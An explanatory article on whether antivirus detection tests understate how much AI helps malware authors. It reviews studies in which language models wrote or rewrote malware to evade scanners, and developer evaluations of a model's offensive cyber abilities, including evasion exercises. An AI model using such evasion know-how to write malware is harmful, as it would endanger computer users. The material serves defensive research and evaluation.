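# Do antivirus detection tests understate how much AI helps malware authors?

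## What do malware detectors do, and what is AI uplift?

Malware is software designed to damage, spy on or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. Antivirus programs, the most common technical defence, try to recognise malware and block it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write almost any kind of program, including malware. Governments, AI companies and security researchers therefore want to know how much these models help people who make malware. A quick and cheap way to estimate this is to test AI-written malware against a set of antivirus products and count how many flag it. Whether a high count means the AI added little depends on what the products examine, how their verdicts are combined into a single figure, and what "help" means when the person asking for it may already know how to write malware.

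### Signatures, classifiers and behaviour

The simplest way to detect malware is to compare a file with the signatures of known threats. A signature is a pattern, or sometimes an exact digital fingerprint, that identifies a particular malicious program. *FDM* (2026), a framework for designing malware detectors, describes how analysts classify a suspicious sample, study it, write a signature, verify it and add it to a database, which then reaches customers' computers through an update. Checking a file against the database is fast, takes little computing power and is accurate for threats already in it. But somebody must have found and analysed the malware first, so a program that an attacker finished yesterday may match nothing. Many products add heuristics, which are rules that catch some new variants by looking for features similar to those of known malware.

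Trained classifiers are statistical models that learn from large collections of malicious and harmless files, then estimate which group a new file belongs to. In Windows' built-in antivirus software, small models on the computer classify a file within milliseconds, and larger models on Microsoft's servers can block a suspicious file before it runs. A classifier can flag a file that no analyst has seen. But it learns from past malware, and *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) cautions that this malware may not resemble what attackers release today.

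Signatures and classifiers of this sort are forms of static detection, which judges a file by its contents without running it. Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does while it runs. Microsoft's software, for example, monitors the sequence of actions a running program takes and blocks certain patterns. It also runs some suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage, and observes the result. Behavioural detection can catch new malware because malware has to act at some point. A new program that starts encrypting every document on a disk is doing what older ransomware did, even if its code is unfamiliar. Outside a sandbox, however, the program is already running by the time its behaviour can be detected. *SafeGuard* (2026) also notes in its comparison of methods that systems that look for departures from normal activity raise more false alarms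 and need a reliable baseline.

Larger organisations usually add endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that watches activity on an endpoint (any device on the network, such as a laptop, phone or server), raises alerts and can stop programs. Young (2021), in *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*, instructed US agencies to adopt EDR because it gives defenders a better view of advanced threats, including malware that keeps changing its form. EDR collects data continuously, so staff can search for an intrusion that nothing blocked at the time. It works only where it is installed and someone responds to the alerts, so Young told agencies to look for gaps in their coverage and to staff the systems properly.

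Most current products mix these methods. In 2013, *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) still described antivirus software as working mainly by looking for traits of known malware, and as less effective against malware tailored to a target. Microsoft now lists more than a dozen separate detection engines in its product. A file that gets past one layer may still be caught by another, which matters when measuring how much AI helps malware authors.

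### From many verdicts to one figure

To check a file quickly, researchers often use a multi-engine scanner, which runs the file past dozens of detectors and reports each verdict. The best known is VirusTotal, which Google owns. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service uses over 70 antivirus scanners and website blocklists. The main result is the fraction of detectors that flag the file as harmful. In the sample report in VirusTotal's *Reports*, 44 of the 60 companies that reviewed a file considered it harmful. Some detectors may give no usable verdict because they cannot process that type of file or run out of time.

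People call this fraction, the share of detectors that flag a given file, the file's "detection rate". The phrase also commonly means the share of malicious files that a given detector flags. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose ten malicious files go through 60 detectors, and the same four detectors flag every file while the other 56 flag none. Each file then has a detection rate of about 7%, while four detectors have a rate of 100% and the rest have a rate of zero.

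Researchers complicate matters further when they turn the fraction into a yes or no. Detectors often disagree, and *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) found that most papers use a threshold, counting a file as malicious if at least a chosen number of engines flag it. *MH-1M* (2025), a large collection of Android apps for malware research, recommends a threshold of four, since a flag from only one or two engines may be a false alarm. Under that rule, all ten files in the invented example count as detected, and a study could report 100% detection for a batch that 56 of 60 products missed. The rule is reasonable for its original purpose of sorting malicious apps from harmless ones, but it doesn't measure how well people are protected. Researchers also haven't agreed on a threshold. *Maat* (2020) found no standard procedure for interpreting VirusTotal's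 results, and pointed out that a threshold that works well now may work badly once VirusTotal changes its scanners.

Even the plain fraction is a poor guide to protection, because it gives every detector equal weight. Abrams (2017) uses market shares to show this in *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*. Four products served about half of the Windows users in one 2017 survey, so a file that only a few popular products flag may threaten fewer people than one that 30 obscure products flag and the popular ones miss. The fraction also depends on when the file is scanned. On 5 June 2017, three of 39 scanners on a rival service flagged a malicious file that Abrams was following. Four days later, 34 of 61 products on VirusTotal flagged it. Such jumps happen partly because VirusTotal shares its results with antivirus companies, which use them to improve their products.

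The detectors on a scanning service also differ from the products that people buy, which can distort the figure in either direction. Antivirus companies often configure their engines specially for VirusTotal, with stronger heuristics or signatures still in testing, so the service may flag a file that the commercial product would let through. But Abrams notes that companies sometimes withhold a detection from public scanners because malware authors use those scanners to check their own work. Multi-engine scanners also leave out much of what a full product does. VirusTotal runs submitted files in a sandbox and records their actions for analysts to read, but the engines behind the fraction do not monitor the program on a victim's computer. *How does the Real-World Protection Test differ from “traditional” static on-demand detection*, from the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, states that a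 full security product would very likely stop some malware that an online scanner misses. The laboratory therefore runs complete products on a computer that visits malicious web pages, and records whether the malware compromises the system.

VirusTotal has long told people not to use its service to compare antivirus products. The features of the service behind that advice also affect the results when people use it to compare AI systems, or to compare AI-written malware with human-written malware.

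### What a malware author has to achieve

Getting past a detector is only part of what a malware author needs to do. The program must also work, reach the victim's computer, go unnoticed for long enough, and achieve the attack's goal, such as stealing data or extorting a ransom.

A failure at any of these points can ruin the attack, and a file scan does not test most of them. A program that crashes as soon as it starts may get no flags on VirusTotal, but it is useless to the malware author and does not count as evasion, which means getting a malicious program past a detector while the program still works. Delivery can also fail for reasons unrelated to the file. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) observed that email and web filters stop most malware because of the reputation of the sender or website, even when the antivirus engine does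 not recognise the file. A low detection rate therefore did not mean that the malware got to run.

A detection test examines only whether the program stays undetected, and only in part, because it scans one file at one moment. An attacker may need the program to stay undetected on a network for weeks while behavioural detection and EDR monitor it. The test also doesn't measure whether the program achieves the attacker's final goal. *What Malware Actually Does* points out that existing detectors classify a file when it arrives and do not analyse what it does after infection. Two programs with identical detection rates could differ enormously in the damage they do.

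### What counts as uplift

Researchers call AI's help "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the term's most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance that is attributable to access to AI. Uplift is therefore the difference between what a person achieves with AI and what the same person would achieve with the other tools available, such as search engines, textbooks, published code and software sold on criminal markets. AI developers have adopted similar wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's danger threshold for cyberattacks, which requires uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

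No one can observe the same person doing the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers instead assign people at random to work with or without the AI, then compare the two groups' results. A detection test does not include this comparison. If 50 of 60 engines flag a program that a novice wrote with AI, the result does not show what the novice would have produced alone, which might have been a worse program or none.

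The answer also depends on the person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which an attack becomes feasible, and the rungs are skills, money, tools and access. Everyone starts with some rungs in place, and the AI matters to the extent that it supplies the missing ones.

A novice lacks many of the skills an attack requires, so AI can add more, but several may still be missing afterwards. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, note that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code prepared by better programmers, and that an AI agent can now write and run such code on demand. For these attackers, uplift is the improvement over ready-made tools. A skilled criminal can already write working malware and may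 gain mostly speed. If AI cuts a week's work to a day and the finished program is no harder to detect, the detection rate stays the same although the uplift is real. A state team has specialists, money and its own tools, so a model that greatly helps a novice might add very little, though the team may be able to use AI in ways that others cannot.

Official forecasts of AI uplift distinguish between types of attacker and stages of an attack. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to give novices moderate uplift in malware and other attack tools over the following two years, "from low base", and organised criminals minimal uplift. It saw a realistic possibility of uplift for the most capable states, because they might hold enough malware to train a specialised model. It expected novices to gain most in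 phishing and other ways of deceiving people, which help deliver malware but would not show up in a scan of it. AI has advanced a great deal since then. The NCSC's May 2025 update, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers would be using AI to help them evade detection and operate at larger scale.

Weaker evidence from experiments also suggests that skill matters. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to 2025 models. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants. Their estimates of uplift for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, so the gap between the groups is only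 tentative evidence. Modelled effects also vary by scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated that current AI raised expected harm in nearly all of its attack scenarios, most in one involving phishing, but lowered it in an espionage scenario.

### Detection as a stand-in for uplift

Trials with people are slow and expensive, while scanning a file takes minutes. This makes the detection rate an attractive proxy, meaning an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one. Most research has to use proxies, and many work well. A good proxy rises and falls with what it stands in for, does so in every group being compared, and keeps doing so when people have a reason to influence it.

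A parent might try to measure how much a tutor has helped a child with essays by counting the mistakes a spell-checker underlines. The count is a fair measure if the tutor taught spelling, the child wrote the essay by hand, and the parent knows how well the child spelled before. It is a bad measure of the quality of the argument, which the spell-checker does not assess. It also stops working once the child can run the spell-checker before handing the essay in, because the count will then be near zero with or without a tutor.

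Like that child, malware authors can check a program against detectors and revise it before anyone else sees it. How much effort this takes, and whether AI reduces it, are empirical questions. So is how accurate detectors are when nobody is trying to fool them.

Security professionals draw conclusions about danger from detection rates. Assured Intelligence (2025) quoted Martin Kraemer, an adviser at the security company KnowBe4, on PromptLock, a malicious program that uses a language model. Kraemer expected it to have "limited to no impact" on defenders for now, because it was still in development and more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal already detected it. He may well have been right about PromptLock, but if the share was just over a third, most of the scanners missed it. The detection rate also doesn't measure how much the language model contributed.

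A high detection rate for AI-written malware shows that the AI gives its user little help only if the scanner's verdict predicts what happens on real computers, the tested file resembles what an attacker would release, and the attacker could do about as well without the AI.

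## Who uses detection results to judge what AI can do for malware authors?

Detection rates appear mostly in academic papers on AI-written malware and in remarks by people at security companies, such as Kraemer's on PromptLock. AI developers use other tests. When OpenAI first gave a model its most serious cybersecurity rating, in September 2026, it relied mainly on evidence that the model could find and exploit security flaws, and it published no antivirus detection rates.

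Most of the academic papers examine whether existing defences can cope with AI-written malware, and a detection rate partly answers that question. Some also conclude that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, but their experiments give much weaker support to this claim about uplift.

### Early experiments with GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The first experiments used models that are now far out of date. In 2023 Marcus Botacin assembled thousands of malware variants from pieces of code written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. *When GANs meet LLMs*, a follow-up paper by Dondapati, Gurram and Botacin, explains that Botacin had compiled the pieces into programs a computer can run and tested them both separately and as complete malware. The programs worked in testing after scripts corrected small errors.

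Two surveys of the field give different accounts of the detection results. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) says that as few as 4 of 55 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged some of the variants. *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that no engine detected some variants and every engine detected others. By either account, detection rates varied widely between variants, which an average would hide. An attacker who can produce thousands of variants can pick the few that evade the most engines.

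Also in 2023, Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues used ChatGPT and two other early systems to make seven malware programs and two attack tools, and confirmed that they worked. Several commercial antivirus and EDR products missed some of these programs, according to *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*. The nine programs show that a model can produce working malware, but they are too few to give a meaningful detection rate.

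A year later, in *Impact of ChatGPT Assisted Polymorphic Malware on Antivirus Detection*, Huang, Pa Pa and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite four test samples that behaved like typical malware into several variants. They then examined how the rewriting affected detection by antivirus products.

In experiments of this kind, the evasion rate can depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose researchers request 400 rewrites, 200 compile, and 40 of the 160 they test get past every product. The evasion rate is 25% of the programs tested, 20% of those that compiled and 10% of those requested. The last figure is the best measure of the model's reliability, but if a script sends the requests, the failures make almost no extra work for an attacker. A rewritten program that compiles may still not do what the original did, and a broken program does not count as evasion.

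Huang and colleagues note that malware authors already had other ways to make variants of a program, and present rewriting by a language model as an additional one. To measure how much the model adds, one would have to run the older methods on the same four samples and compare the quality, speed and cost.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* notes that GPT-3 struggled to write a complete malicious program from a single request. But in 2026, an OpenAI model wrote working attacks on a well-protected web browser without human guidance.

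### Newer studies of rewritten and original malware

*LLMalMorph* (2025) also tested rewriting, with more samples and more attention to whether the rewritten programs worked. It used an open-source language model to produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware programs whose source code was available to the researchers. On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than the program they came from.

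The 73% are variants whose detection rate fell, but many engines still detected most of them. The average drop was 10 to 15% for three of the more complex samples and 31% for one simple sample. If 50 of 70 engines flagged an original program, a 15% drop would leave 42 or 43 flagging the variant, and a defender using one of those products would still be protected. However, the results depended heavily on the detector. Against a single trained classifier, certain kinds of rewriting succeeded up to 91% of the time on particular samples.

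*LLMalMorph* checked whether variants still behaved like the originals, which many detection studies leave uncertain. In four of the ten samples, at least 66% of the evasive variants did, so up to about a third of the apparent successes in those samples may have been damaged programs. When a variant failed to compile, a researcher experienced with this kind of malware repaired it by hand. *LLMalMorph* argues that an attacker could make these repairs knowing only the programming language, Windows and some common code libraries. A novice lacks this knowledge and is also unlikely to start with the source code of working malware, so the results mostly apply to people who can already program.

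Other researchers have had models write malware from scratch. In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) wrote 120 descriptions of what an attacker might want a program to do. They gave each description to eight small open models, once for Windows and once for Linux, for a total of 1,920 attempts. In each attempt, several copies of a model shared the work of planning the program, writing its parts and joining them. Of the attempts, 977 (51%) produced a program that could run.

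About 46% of these programs drew no flags from any engine on VirusTotal, and on average about 5% of the engines flagged a program. Saha and Shukla conclude that current defences have notable gaps. They stress that a low detection rate does not make a program harmless, and their sandbox tests support this, since each program showed several kinds of suspicious behaviour.

Some of the detection rates may also have been low because many of the programs were not very dangerous. The most common capability, present in 67% of them, was scanning, which includes searching the computer for information, as legitimate software often does. The sandbox had no network connection, so the programs could not complete an attack that involved sending stolen data to a remote server. The experiment shows that small models can write programs with malicious features that many antivirus engines miss, but not how many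 of those programs would have been useful to a criminal.

Saha and Shukla trained seven standard classifiers on records of what ordinary malware and harmless programs do when they run. In a test, each classifier caught between 84 and 93% of ordinary malware and between 63 and 76% of the AI-written programs. The AI-written programs were therefore harder to recognise by their behaviour, but each classifier on its own still caught more of them than the 54% that at least one VirusTotal engine flagged.

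Detection rates in the study also failed to distinguish the model that was best at producing programs from the one that was worst. Of the eight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did best, succeeding in 81% of attempts, and CodeLlama-7B did worst, at 35%. Yet the share of their programs that no engine flagged was nearly the same, at 47% and 46%, even though Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave its user more than twice as many programs for the same number of requests. All eight models are also tiny by current standards. The researchers left out commercial models because those often refuse such requests, so the results are little guide to what the strongest models could do for someone who got around their refusals.

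In their successor to the GPT-3 study, Dondapati and colleagues linked the commercial coding assistant GitHub Copilot to a neural network trained to fool detectors, and generated thousands of variants. Like GPT-3, Copilot needed several attempts to write a working piece of malware, but it produced more pieces, and more varied ones, for each request. Detection rates again ranged from low to high. The paper lists evasion of "up to 20" real antivirus products among its findings, with no total beside the figure, and 20 out of 25 would be a much stronger result than 20 out of 70. Even with a total, the figure would reflect two AI systems working together. The neural network chose changes that should reduce detection, but most of them would have broken the program if Copilot had not written code to keep it working. Finding out how much the language model contributed would require testing each system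 on its own.

The most recent of these papers, *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College Cork. It studies "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI tool writes it. The researchers used Cursor, an AI code editor, and let it choose the underlying model, so the results can't be attributed to any one model. Cursor wrote a short script that collected a folder's contents and sent them to a server. It then wrote six more versions, each meant to evade detection rules that caught the earlier ones, and all six succeeded. Software that monitored the scripts as they ran was much harder to evade, because every version did the same thing.

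Roedig and colleagues got their six-out-of-six result against weak defences: their own simple rules, which Cursor had also written, rather than commercial antivirus products. They chose this setup so they could see exactly why a script did or did not match. The result supports their argument that defenders should rely more on behaviour, but it doesn't show how often such scripts would get past the software people actually use.

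Their review of earlier work describes an experiment by Acosta-Bermejo and colleagues in which VirusTotal missed the malware from one way of using a language model and consistently detected the malware from another. When researchers compare models by detection rate, the results can therefore depend as much on how they obtained the malware as on the models' ability.

### Why these experiments don't measure uplift

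None of these studies included a group of people doing the same work without AI. The Cork team came closest to addressing the question of skill. They gave Cursor simple instructions of the sort a novice might write, and found that its output needed no manual corrections. But they were computer scientists, who could have noticed and fixed a problem. A real novice might have given worse instructions, or might have done nearly as well without AI by downloading someone else's script.

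Researchers also disagree about what a low detection rate means. *RedCode* (2024), a set of safety tests for AI systems that write and run code, includes requests to write malware. It reports how often a model refuses, how another model rates the code, and whether VirusTotal flags it. It treats a flag as a sign that the model can write real malware. VirusTotal flagged some programs by GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder, which the paper calls alarming. But detection scores were low overall, and *RedCode* says this suggests a large gap between AI-written and human-written malware.

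Saha and Shukla interpreted their results in the opposite way. One of the models they tested, CodeLlama-7B, also appears in *RedCode*, where it scored zero on VirusTotal. *RedCode* treats a zero as a sign that the model is bad at writing malware, whereas *MalGEN* treats programs that engines fail to flag as a sign of weakness in the defences. Kraemer found it reassuring that many scanners flagged PromptLock, but by the reasoning in *RedCode*, the same flags would be worrying.

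A file may escape detection because it is new and effective, or because it barely does anything. Many engines may flag a file because its author copied well-known malware, and such a file could be useless against a protected computer but still damage an unprotected one. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to run the program and see whether it achieves the attacker's aim. If it does, the detection rate becomes more informative because it describes a program known to be dangerous. The detection rate alone can't show which of two models writes better malware.

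### What OpenAI uses instead

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical cybersecurity level, which is above High. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

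Neither condition refers to antivirus software. Evasion matters for the second, because an attack on a well-defended organisation will probably fail if its security staff notice in time. But the condition concerns whether the whole attack succeeds. A model could meet it with a program that half of all scanners recognised, if the target did not use those scanners, but not with one that evaded every scanner and then failed to do its job.

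On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was at the Critical level. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Because of this rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and restricted access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

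The evidence came from automated tests and from experiments that OpenAI's security experts supervised. In one automated test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn known flaws in a widely used browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns in the model's system card (its report on safety tests) that Astra may have seen some of these flaws during training. The company therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

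The expert-led experiments matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it found several previously unknown flaws and within 12 hours had used one to gain more control of the computer than it was supposed to have.

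These tests measure what the model can do by itself, and like the detection studies they have no comparison group of people working without AI. They do test a result that an attacker would want, on software that many people use. A successful 41-hour attack also makes it easier than a list of antivirus verdicts does to estimate how much time and expert labour such a model could save a skilled attacker.

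OpenAI does not use an antivirus detection rate as its threshold for Critical, and there is no sign that any other developer does. For instance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's threshold, which concerns uplift beyond publicly available research and tools. Errors in detection rates are therefore more likely to mislead readers of research papers and security news than to change a developer's decision about whether a model is safe to release.

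### Irregular's evasion challenges

Evasion is a small part of testing for the most advanced models. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cybersecurity abilities, includes it in a set of short exercises called Atomic Challenges. The other exercises cover attacking simulated networks and finding and exploiting software flaws.

OpenAI has used Irregular's tests for several models. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes work that also appears in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, with evasion as one of several types of challenge. Irregular found that GPT-5 was better than its predecessors at planning an attack in several steps, but sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to follow it. Overall, Irregular judged that the model fell short of being "a dependable offensive security tool". It based this on the model's performance across all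 the challenges and a close reading of how the model approached them.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives separate scores for evasion and the other abilities, so readers can see what the result would have been if evasion had been the only test.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol (rated High) | GPT-6 Astra (rated Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
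| Attacks in several stages, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short exercises: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The two models look the same on evasion alone. Anyone judging Astra's danger by that score would have missed an increase in ability that OpenAI considered large enough to justify a higher risk rating and a delayed release. The evasion score had room to rise, unlike the scores for the other short exercises, which were already close to the maximum.

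AI may still be getting better at evasion despite this result, because the whole set contains only 22 short exercises and the evasion score rests on a small number of them. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once and succeeded every time in the other two categories, so the two exercises it never solved must have involved evasion. An average near 50% could therefore come from a mix of exercises that both models find easy and exercises that neither can do, and such a mix would barely reflect improvement on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

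The evasion score also measures something different from a VirusTotal detection rate. It is the share of attempts in which the model completed a task, while a detection rate is the share of engines that flag a file or the share of files flagged. Irregular does not publish details of the exercises, including which defences the model faced, so outsiders can't tell how closely those defences resemble the security software on an ordinary office network. Other tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), replace short exercises with a whole simulated company network, where the model has to find and exploit a route of attack by itself.

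## How accurate are detection rates when nobody is trying to evade them?

If antivirus products miss half of a batch of AI-written malware, the AI has probably made a difference if they normally miss only 1% of malware, but the result may have nothing to do with AI if they normally miss half. Published estimates of the normal miss rate cover almost that whole range.

### Laboratory tests

The highest estimates come from commercial testing laboratories. In April 2022 AV-TEST gave 17 of 20 products full marks for protection and put the industry's average detection rate for never-before-seen malware at 99.8%. Early that year, SE Labs found that about ten products scored above 99% in most of its tests. Bridges, Oesch and colleagues are sceptical of these figures. In a later revision of their 2020 paper, *Beyond the Hype*, they argue that a test in which nearly every product gets top marks is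 too easy to show which products are better.

The researchers' own results were far lower. The team, nearly half of them from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sent 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious, across a simulated network. They tested four commercial products, whose makers insisted on anonymity. Two ran on the computers, one using signatures and the other a trained classifier. The other two used classifiers to inspect files crossing the network. Each product caught between 34% and 55% of the malware, and all four together caught 67%.

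The 226 files that were deliberately hard to detect explain little of the gap, since leaving them out raises the range only to about 37–60%. The mix of file types mattered more. The classifier on the computers caught 82% of 800 ordinary malicious Windows programs but flagged no documents, which pulled its overall rate down to 34%. A test with more programs and fewer documents would have given the same product a much higher detection rate.

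*AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023), a much larger follow-up conducted for a US Navy competition, tested eight detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. The researchers put each file on a fresh virtual computer, waited about 90 seconds to see whether the detector flagged it, then opened the file and waited again so the detector could look for malicious behaviour. The six products designed to run on a user's computer caught between 45% and 65% of the malware. A detector that runs files from the network in a separate environment did best, at 79%.

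Both tests included malicious programs that the researchers believed no antivirus company had seen. Signatures almost always missed them:

| Test | Detectors | Ordinary malicious Windows programs caught | Never-seen malicious programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Hype* | 1 using signatures | 37% | 3.5% |
| *Beyond the Hype* | 3 using classifiers | 70–82% | 40–55% |
| *AI ATAC 1* | 2 using signatures | 68–77% | about 4% |
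| *AI ATAC 1* | 6 using classifiers | 60–94% | 28–60% |

The last column is the better baseline for AI-written malware, because newly generated programs are also new to the detectors. A classifier that misses half of them does about as well as classifiers did on new malware in these tests. In *AI ATAC 1*, about 23% of the never-seen programs escaped all eight detectors, compared with 2% of the known ones. Saha and Shukla found that a higher share of their AI-written programs, 46%, drew no flags on VirusTotal, but the programs and detectors differ too much to attribute the difference to AI. A fair comparison would need new human-written programs that do similar things.

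The Oak Ridge figures probably understate what the products could do on an ordinary computer. Neither test allowed internet access, so products could not check suspicious files against their makers' servers as they normally would. In the follow-up, the researchers made little effort to check that the malware worked once opened, and a behavioural detector can't catch a program that does nothing. They also did not verify that every file in their malware collection was malicious, so a product that correctly ignored a harmless file could be scored as missing malware. The never-seen programs in the second test came from the team behind the first, so the two tests aren't fully independent.

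### Fifty home users

Laboratory tests also leave out the user. Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues point out in *Are They Real?* that such tests show little about how protection varies with what people do, how their machines are set up and which threats they meet.

*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers followed 50 home users from November 2011 through February 2012. The participants bought identical laptops at a discount and used them as they normally would. All the laptops ran the same antivirus product, whose maker partly funded the study. Each month the participants brought their laptops in, and the researchers searched them for threats the product had missed.

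The product caught 95 threats and missed 20, a detection rate of 83%. Twelve of the missed items were "unwanted software", such as browser toolbars that people had installed without realising it. Without those, the rate rises to 92%. Two commercial laboratories had given the same product 98% and 99% for the same period. Even at 92%, the product missed four to eight times as large a share of threats in people's homes as in the laboratories.

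Treating each threat as independent gives the 92% detection rate a 95% confidence interval of about 85 to 96%, which is still below the laboratory results. The true uncertainty is larger because the threats were not independent, since one user accounted for 28 of the detections. The 92% may also be too high, because the researchers removed unwanted software from the misses but not from the detections, and they could not be sure they had found everything the product missed.

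The result also depends on what counts as a threat. The researchers saved 19 of the 20 missed items and rescanned them several months after the study, and the product still flagged none. Its maker may not have considered toolbars and advertising software malicious, in which case part of the gap reflects a disagreement about definitions.

The home users' product had daily updates and an internet connection, and it faced whatever malware the users encountered. The Oak Ridge products worked offline on a collection that included many unusual files, so the home users' product unsurprisingly had the higher detection rate. The home-user study is too old and too small to show how well antivirus software protects people today, but it is good evidence that a laboratory score can exceed what users get.

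### Why a multi-engine count is a poor ruler

Many studies of AI-written malware use VirusTotal, which introduces further errors because its engines' verdicts change quickly. *Maat* found that only 15% of the Android apps in one collection had exactly the same verdicts on 12 April 2019 as on 26 April.

The number of engines that flag an app can stay the same even when individual engines change their verdicts. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares VirusTotal reports from July and November 2019 on ten malicious apps, which had not changed in between. One app had the same number of flags both times only because one engine had started flagging it and another had stopped. Two apps lost correct flags because VirusTotal had dropped the engines that flagged them from the apps' reports.

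Zhu and colleagues studied these changes on a larger scale, collecting daily verdicts on more than 14,000 files for over a year. According to the summary in *Beyond the Hype*, individual engines often reversed their verdicts, but counting a file as malicious when it had more than a set number of flags was reliable for many mid-range thresholds. VirusTotal can therefore separate malicious files from harmless ones well but still be poor at finer measurements. A file with 40 flags is very probably malware, but a drop from 40 flags to 35 might mean either that someone improved the malware or only that the researchers scanned it in a different week.

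Zhu and colleagues also compared 36 desktop antivirus products with their VirusTotal versions, which on average caught more malware and raised more false alarms. For those products, a VirusTotal scan would tend to overstate protection. The lack of behavioural detection tends to make scans understate it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. AV-Comparatives warns that an online scanner's results may not even match a simple file scan by the full product.

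The engines' verdicts are not independent either. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) measures how often 93 engines agreed with one another in old VirusTotal reports. Several were alternative or test versions of other engines, so one company could contribute more than one verdict. The number of these engines on VirusTotal also grew from 26 in May 2006 to 57 in May 2016, with about one joining or leaving each month.

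Good detectors should agree about obvious malware, so agreement between engines does not prove that their makers copy one another. But engines that draw on the same information, such as the results VirusTotal shares, can make the same mistake. If ten engines rely on one source, one new entry there could add ten flags to a file, which would look like ten separate confirmations even though only one analyst had examined the malware.

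Researchers can compare AI-written and human-written malware more accurately by scanning both sets on the same day with the same engines, then repeating the scans later. Comparing new scans of AI-written files with published figures for older malware mixes the effect of AI with changes in the scanner.

### Attacks with several steps

Even an accurate verdict on a file covers only one step of an attack. An intruder may also steal passwords, move to other computers and copy data, and EDR may detect any of these steps. If a product had an independent 50% chance of flagging each step, it would raise at least one alert in 98% of six-step attacks (1 − 0.5⁶). By this reasoning, a file's detection rate could greatly understate how likely defenders are to notice the attack.

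An alert helps only if a person or the software recognises it as part of an attack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tests EDR products by imitating known groups of attackers and recording which steps each product detects. Shen and colleagues reanalysed the published results in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024). They graphed which steps in each attack made others possible, then checked whether products detected the crucial steps and connected them.

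*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports that that analysis covered 37 vendors and about 16,400 detection results. According to its summary, an alert about a single step is not strong enough evidence for an EDR product to act on, so an effective response requires connecting alerts across the attack. Shen and colleagues also found that some vendors' performance claims contradicted the results on MITRE's own website. A vendor can truthfully report detecting many steps even if its product never linked them into one attack.

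False alarms are so numerous that analysts can easily miss an isolated alert. Prinos and Brush, who work for a company that sells automated security testing, cite a four-year study of network alerts in which analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only about 0.01% were associated with real attacks, or two or three in every 24,000. The calculated 98% chance of an alert is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that anyone stops the attack.

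### What a careful test should report

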